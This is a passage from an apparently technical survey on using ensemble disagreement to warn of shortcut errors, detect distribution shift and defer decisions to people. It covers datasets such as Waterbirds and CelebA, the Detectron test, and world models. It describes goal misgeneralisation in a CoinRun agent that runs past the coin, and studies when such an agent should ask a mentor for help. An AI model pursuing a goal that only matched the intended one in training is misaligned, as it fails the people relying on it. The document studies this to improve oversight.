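Most of the false alarms come from the bird member's own mistakes. If it were wrong on 2% of pictures instead of 10%, 68 deferrals would catch 49 errors. It is also optimistic to assume that its mistakes are independent of the background. A member that still partly uses the background would be wrong more often on minority pictures. If its accuracy on those pictures were 50%, it would catch only 25 errors.

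The bird member is also less accurate on these pictures, with 100 errors to the background member's 50. When the two disagree, the background member is right 95 times out of 140. DivDis's label queries, applied to this mix of pictures, would therefore usually select the background member, which is the wrong head. A pair's disagreements can still be a useful warning even when they are a poor guide to which member to keep.

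Deferral also affects the groups differently. In the example, a person sees 90% of the minority pictures and 10% of the rest. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on discrimination in AI-assisted decisions, warns that abstaining on uncertain cases can widen accuracy gaps between groups and may even lower accuracy for the group already worst off. Both rates should therefore be reported by group.

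Some work outside shortcut research compares deferral rules at the same deferral rate. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) uses a model to choose laboratory experiments that might discover enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity. Skipping the 20% of experiments on which models disagreed most gave a success rate 10.7% higher than skipping the 20% with the least confident predictions. That disagreement reflected noisy labels, though, and noise does not push all models towards the same wrong answer the way a shortcut does.

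### Finding minority examples to label

The best evidence that disagreement can pick out minority examples comes from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023), which compares a fully trained network with a copy saved at 10%, 20% or 50% of the same training run. The method ranks held-out examples by the divergence between the two networks' predictions, obtains labels for the top 20, 100 or 500, and uses these to retrain the last layer of the final network.

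They tested this on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The last is a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which the shortcut is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims. The table gives the percentage of selected examples that belong to the worst groups:

| How examples were selected | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 50 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
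| Disagreement with the early copy | 67 | 2 | 24 | 4 |
| Disagreement with a dropout version | 55 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| Mistakes of the final network (needs labels) | 45 | 25 | 51 | 4 |

Disagreement increased the share on every dataset without using any labels, but it would be a weak warning on CelebA. If the early copy selected 500 of the 9,934 held-out faces, about 10 of them (2%) would be blond men, out of 91 in the held-out set. Deferring 5% of the faces would therefore catch 11% of the blond men. Dropout would catch about 65 of the 91 at the same deferral rate, but its advantage disappeared on CivilComments and MultiNLI.

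The retrained networks reached worst-group accuracies of 93.0% on Waterbirds, 83.9% on CelebA, 79.1% on CivilComments and 70.7% on MultiNLI. Selecting the examples at random gave 91.1%, 80.2%, 80.5% and 65.0% respectively, so most of the benefit came from retraining rather than the choice of examples. LaBonte and colleagues also note that random selection was competitive.

### Why an early copy can differ where another seed does not

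LaBonte and colleagues also prove a result that helps to explain the selection. Each network's output is a weighted sum of a core feature $\phi_c$, a shortcut feature $\phi_s$ and some irrelevant features. The two networks have the same features and differ only in how they divide a fixed total weight between the first two. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are their weights on the shortcut, their outputs differ by

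$$(\beta_1 - \beta_2)(\phi_s - \phi_c).$$

The two features partly cancel on majority examples, where they have the same sign, so the difference is larger on minority examples, where they have opposite signs. This holds whichever network relies more on the shortcut. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell during training, so the early copy was better on minority examples.

The same formula shows the problem with comparing networks trained from different seeds. If both networks rely on the shortcut equally, $\beta_1 - \beta_2$ is zero and they agree on minority and majority examples alike. Networks at different stages of training are more likely to differ, because the shortcut dominates early and other features may gain some weight later.

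Suppose both features have size 1, the early copy has weights of 0.2 on the bird and 0.8 on the background, and the final network has 0.4 and 0.6. For a waterbird on water, both outputs are 1. For a waterbird on land, they are −0.6 and −0.2. Because these outputs differ, ranking pictures by the distance between the two outputs puts this one near the top. But both outputs are negative, so both networks classify the bird as a landbird, and a rule that defers only when the predicted classes differ would not defer on this picture.

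The theorem leaves out much of what happens in real networks, since it assumes fixed features and compares examples whose features have equal strength. LaBonte and colleagues expect their method to do worse under complete correlation. That fits the formula, because the training data then does little to move the network's weight away from the shortcut.

### A committee that is wrong together

Agreement can identify minority examples too, provided that the labels are known. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, train 30 to 40 small classifiers on random subsets of the data, so that most of them learn the shortcut. A training example then gets the weight

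$$w = \frac{1}{k/m + 0.02},$$

where $k$ of the $m$ classifiers predict its label correctly. An example that all of them get right has a weight of about 1, and one that none of them gets right has a weight of 50. A separate main classifier trains on the weighted examples.

On CelebA hair colour, worst-group accuracy was 38.5% without weights and 64.1% when a single biased classifier set them. It was 81.3% with the committee and 85.5% when the main classifier also helped train the committee. A committee of biased classifiers therefore locates the minority much more reliably than a single one does.

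But this signal can't serve as a warning after training, when there are no labels. Suppose 38 of 40 classifiers answer "dark". They disagree by the same amount whether the person has dark hair or is a blond man, and only the label distinguishes the two cases.

Kim and colleagues also compared pairs of biased classifiers that started from different initial weights, and counted the minority faces on which their predictions differed. They conclude that these classifiers are sensitive to initialisation. This counts against the strongest version of the shared-error argument, that seeds make no difference on minority examples. But they counted disagreements only on minority faces, so we can't tell from this result whether disagreement would distinguish minority faces from majority ones.

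### Trained disagreement as a test for change

In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) train networks to contradict a classifier, much as D-BAT does, but they do it to test whether the classifier still works on new data. They reason that if the training data determine the answers on the new inputs, a network cannot easily contradict the classifier there without also getting worse on familiar inputs. Easy disagreement therefore suggests that the classifier may be unreliable on the new data.

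Their method, the Detectron, works in four steps:

1. Take a small batch of new, unlabelled inputs.
2. Train a network to fit the training labels and contradict the original classifier on the batch. For a batch of $n$ inputs, each contradiction has a weight of $1/(n+1)$, so contradicting the whole batch is worth less than one training example.
3. Train up to four more networks, each on the inputs that no earlier one has contradicted, and record the share of the batch contradicted by at least one network.
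4. Repeat this with 100 batches of unseen data from the original source, and raise an alarm if the new batch's share is higher than in 95% of them.

On Camelyon17, this detected the move to a new hospital from very few patches. The table gives the share of real changes detected when the false alarm rate is 5%:

| Camelyon17 | 10 patches | 20 patches | 50 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deep ensemble, disagreement | 10% | 11% | 13% |
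| Plain deep ensemble, entropy | 14% | 26% | 82% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 97% | 100% | 96% |

Even with 50 patches, the plain ensemble's disagreement detected changes at a rate hardly above the false alarm rate. Its entropy detected them much more often at that sample size, which suggests that the members' predictions became less confident but still agreed. The Detectron's lead was smaller on newly collected photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes. With ten images, it detected 37% of changes, compared with 33% for the plain ensemble's entropy and 23% for its disagreement.

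These tests assess whole batches, so an alarm does not identify which predictions are wrong. A batch with the same mix of backgrounds as the training set contains no change to detect, even if the classifier gets every minority picture wrong. An alarm could also come from networks that only detect the new hospital's stain, as D-BAT's second network might. Accuracy fell under every change in the main experiments, so these results do not show how often a harmless change of stain would trigger an alarm.

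One result does concern individual inputs. In experiments on the CIFAR-10 classes, Ginsberg and colleagues trained up to ten contradicting networks and measured accuracy on the original task for the images that none of them had contradicted. Accuracy rose as they added networks, so the images contradicted early were more likely to be misclassified. But training has to stop in time, because the gap between new and familiar batches was largest after about 50 steps, and with much longer training the networks contradicted nearly everything in both.

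### Disagreeing only on what is new

Stopping training early is the main idea of an older method that does give a warning for each input. In *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020) consider a hospital whose weekly X-rays may include a disease absent from its classifier's training data. They make several copies of the trained classifier and continue training each one on the labelled data plus all the week's unlabelled X-rays. Each copy is trained with a single arbitrary label for all the unlabelled X-rays, and the label differs between copies.

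An arbitrary label on an X-ray of a familiar disease usually conflicts with the labels of many similar X-rays. For a new disease there is no such conflict, so the copies learn their arbitrary labels faster. If training stops when accuracy on held-out familiar images begins to fall, the copies agree on the known diseases and disagree on the new one. Țifrea and colleagues prove this for a two-layer network on data that form well-separated clusters.

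Shortcut research needs measurements of false alarms at a fixed detection rate. One test measured them with ensembles trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, treating the other five as new. At a threshold that caught 95% of images from the new classes, a plain ensemble wrongly flagged 61% of familiar images, while an ensemble trained to disagree flagged 43%. On CIFAR-100, with 50 known and 50 new classes, the figures were 65% and 59%. Training members to disagree therefore reduced false alarms, but a person would still have to check a large share of familiar images.

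Nobody seems to have tried this method on minority examples. It could fail there because it depends on new inputs looking unfamiliar, and a minority example combines familiar parts. For example, a network that relies on the background would treat a mallard in front of trees as a familiar landbird. Labelling the mallard "waterbird" would then conflict with what the network has learned, and early stopping would preserve the wrong answer along with the right ones.

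### An agent that asks a mentor

For an agent that acts step by step, the warning also has to come before the mistake. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. In training, the coin is always at the far right of the level, so the agent learns to run right and runs past the coin when it is elsewhere. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The training levels correspond to complete correlation, with the coin as the core feature and the right-hand wall as the shortcut.

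The agent could hand control to a mentor, a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places. Trinh and colleagues used 1,000 levels to test five rules for when to ask, all based on how uncertain the agent was about its next action. All five worked better than never asking. But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and seldom when it met the coin in an unusual place. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some of the help came early enough.

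An anomaly detector that used the agent's internal features did about as well as asking for help at random. To find out why, Trinh and colleagues used the test levels to train two rules for when to ask, which would be impossible in practice. The rule that received the raw image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that received only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, but it had learned to ask near ledges rather than to respond to the coin. The agent's features apparently contained little or no information about the coin.

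None of these rules used an ensemble. Pagliardini and colleagues' objection to fixed feature extractors would also apply to an ensemble whose heads share features, because the heads cannot disagree about the coin if those features leave it out. Separately trained agents could avoid this problem only if at least one learned to represent the coin.

A larger follow-up suggests that random asking can work well in more than one game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including maze puzzles, video games and simulated robot arms. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random with a well-chosen probability beat more sophisticated rules in several. Among rules trained with access to the test conditions, those given the raw observations outperformed those given only the agent's internal state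 in 15 of the 19 environments.

Danesh and colleagues also propose a way to set the threshold for asking for help without access to the test conditions. They train a weaker agent on fewer tasks, have the original agent act as its expert, and choose the rule for asking that works best for this pair on the training tasks. Using the true test results to choose the rule instead helped little in most environments. The procedure may be less reliable for shortcut errors, because an agent that follows a shortcut is confident when it fails, whereas the weaker agent fails from lack of practice. Danesh and colleagues tested confidence scores, anomaly detection and learned rules, but not ensembles trained to disagree.

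### Where disagreement stops ranking errors

A recent study did test disagreement among separately trained predictors. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, examined world models, networks that predict how an agent's actions will change its surroundings. Five predictors, trained from different seeds on top of one fixed image encoder, predicted the movements of a simulated running animal. Vakalis then measured how well their disagreement ranked the predictions by error, where a correlation of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is none:

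| Actions | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| From a policy trained for the task | 0.678 | 0.635 to 0.719 |
| Random | 0.027 | −0.029 to 0.080 |

Disagreement predicted error well close to the training data, but no better than chance for random actions, where a warning would be more valuable. In a follow-up, disagreement was worse at ranking predictions by error both when the starting situation was less familiar and when the actions were. Average disagreement could still be higher for random actions, which would help to recognise them as unfamiliar. But among random actions, asking for help on the predictions with the most disagreement would catch hardly more of the large errors than asking at random.

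For these five predictors, an equal mix of disagreement and a measure of how far an input lies from the training data ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone. When Vakalis applied the same mix to two other kinds of world model, the correlation fell from 0.776 to 0.756 for one and from 0.417 to 0.388 for the other. Disagreement alone remained informative in both, so Vakalis recommends it as the default and advises retesting any added measure like this before using it with a different kind of model.
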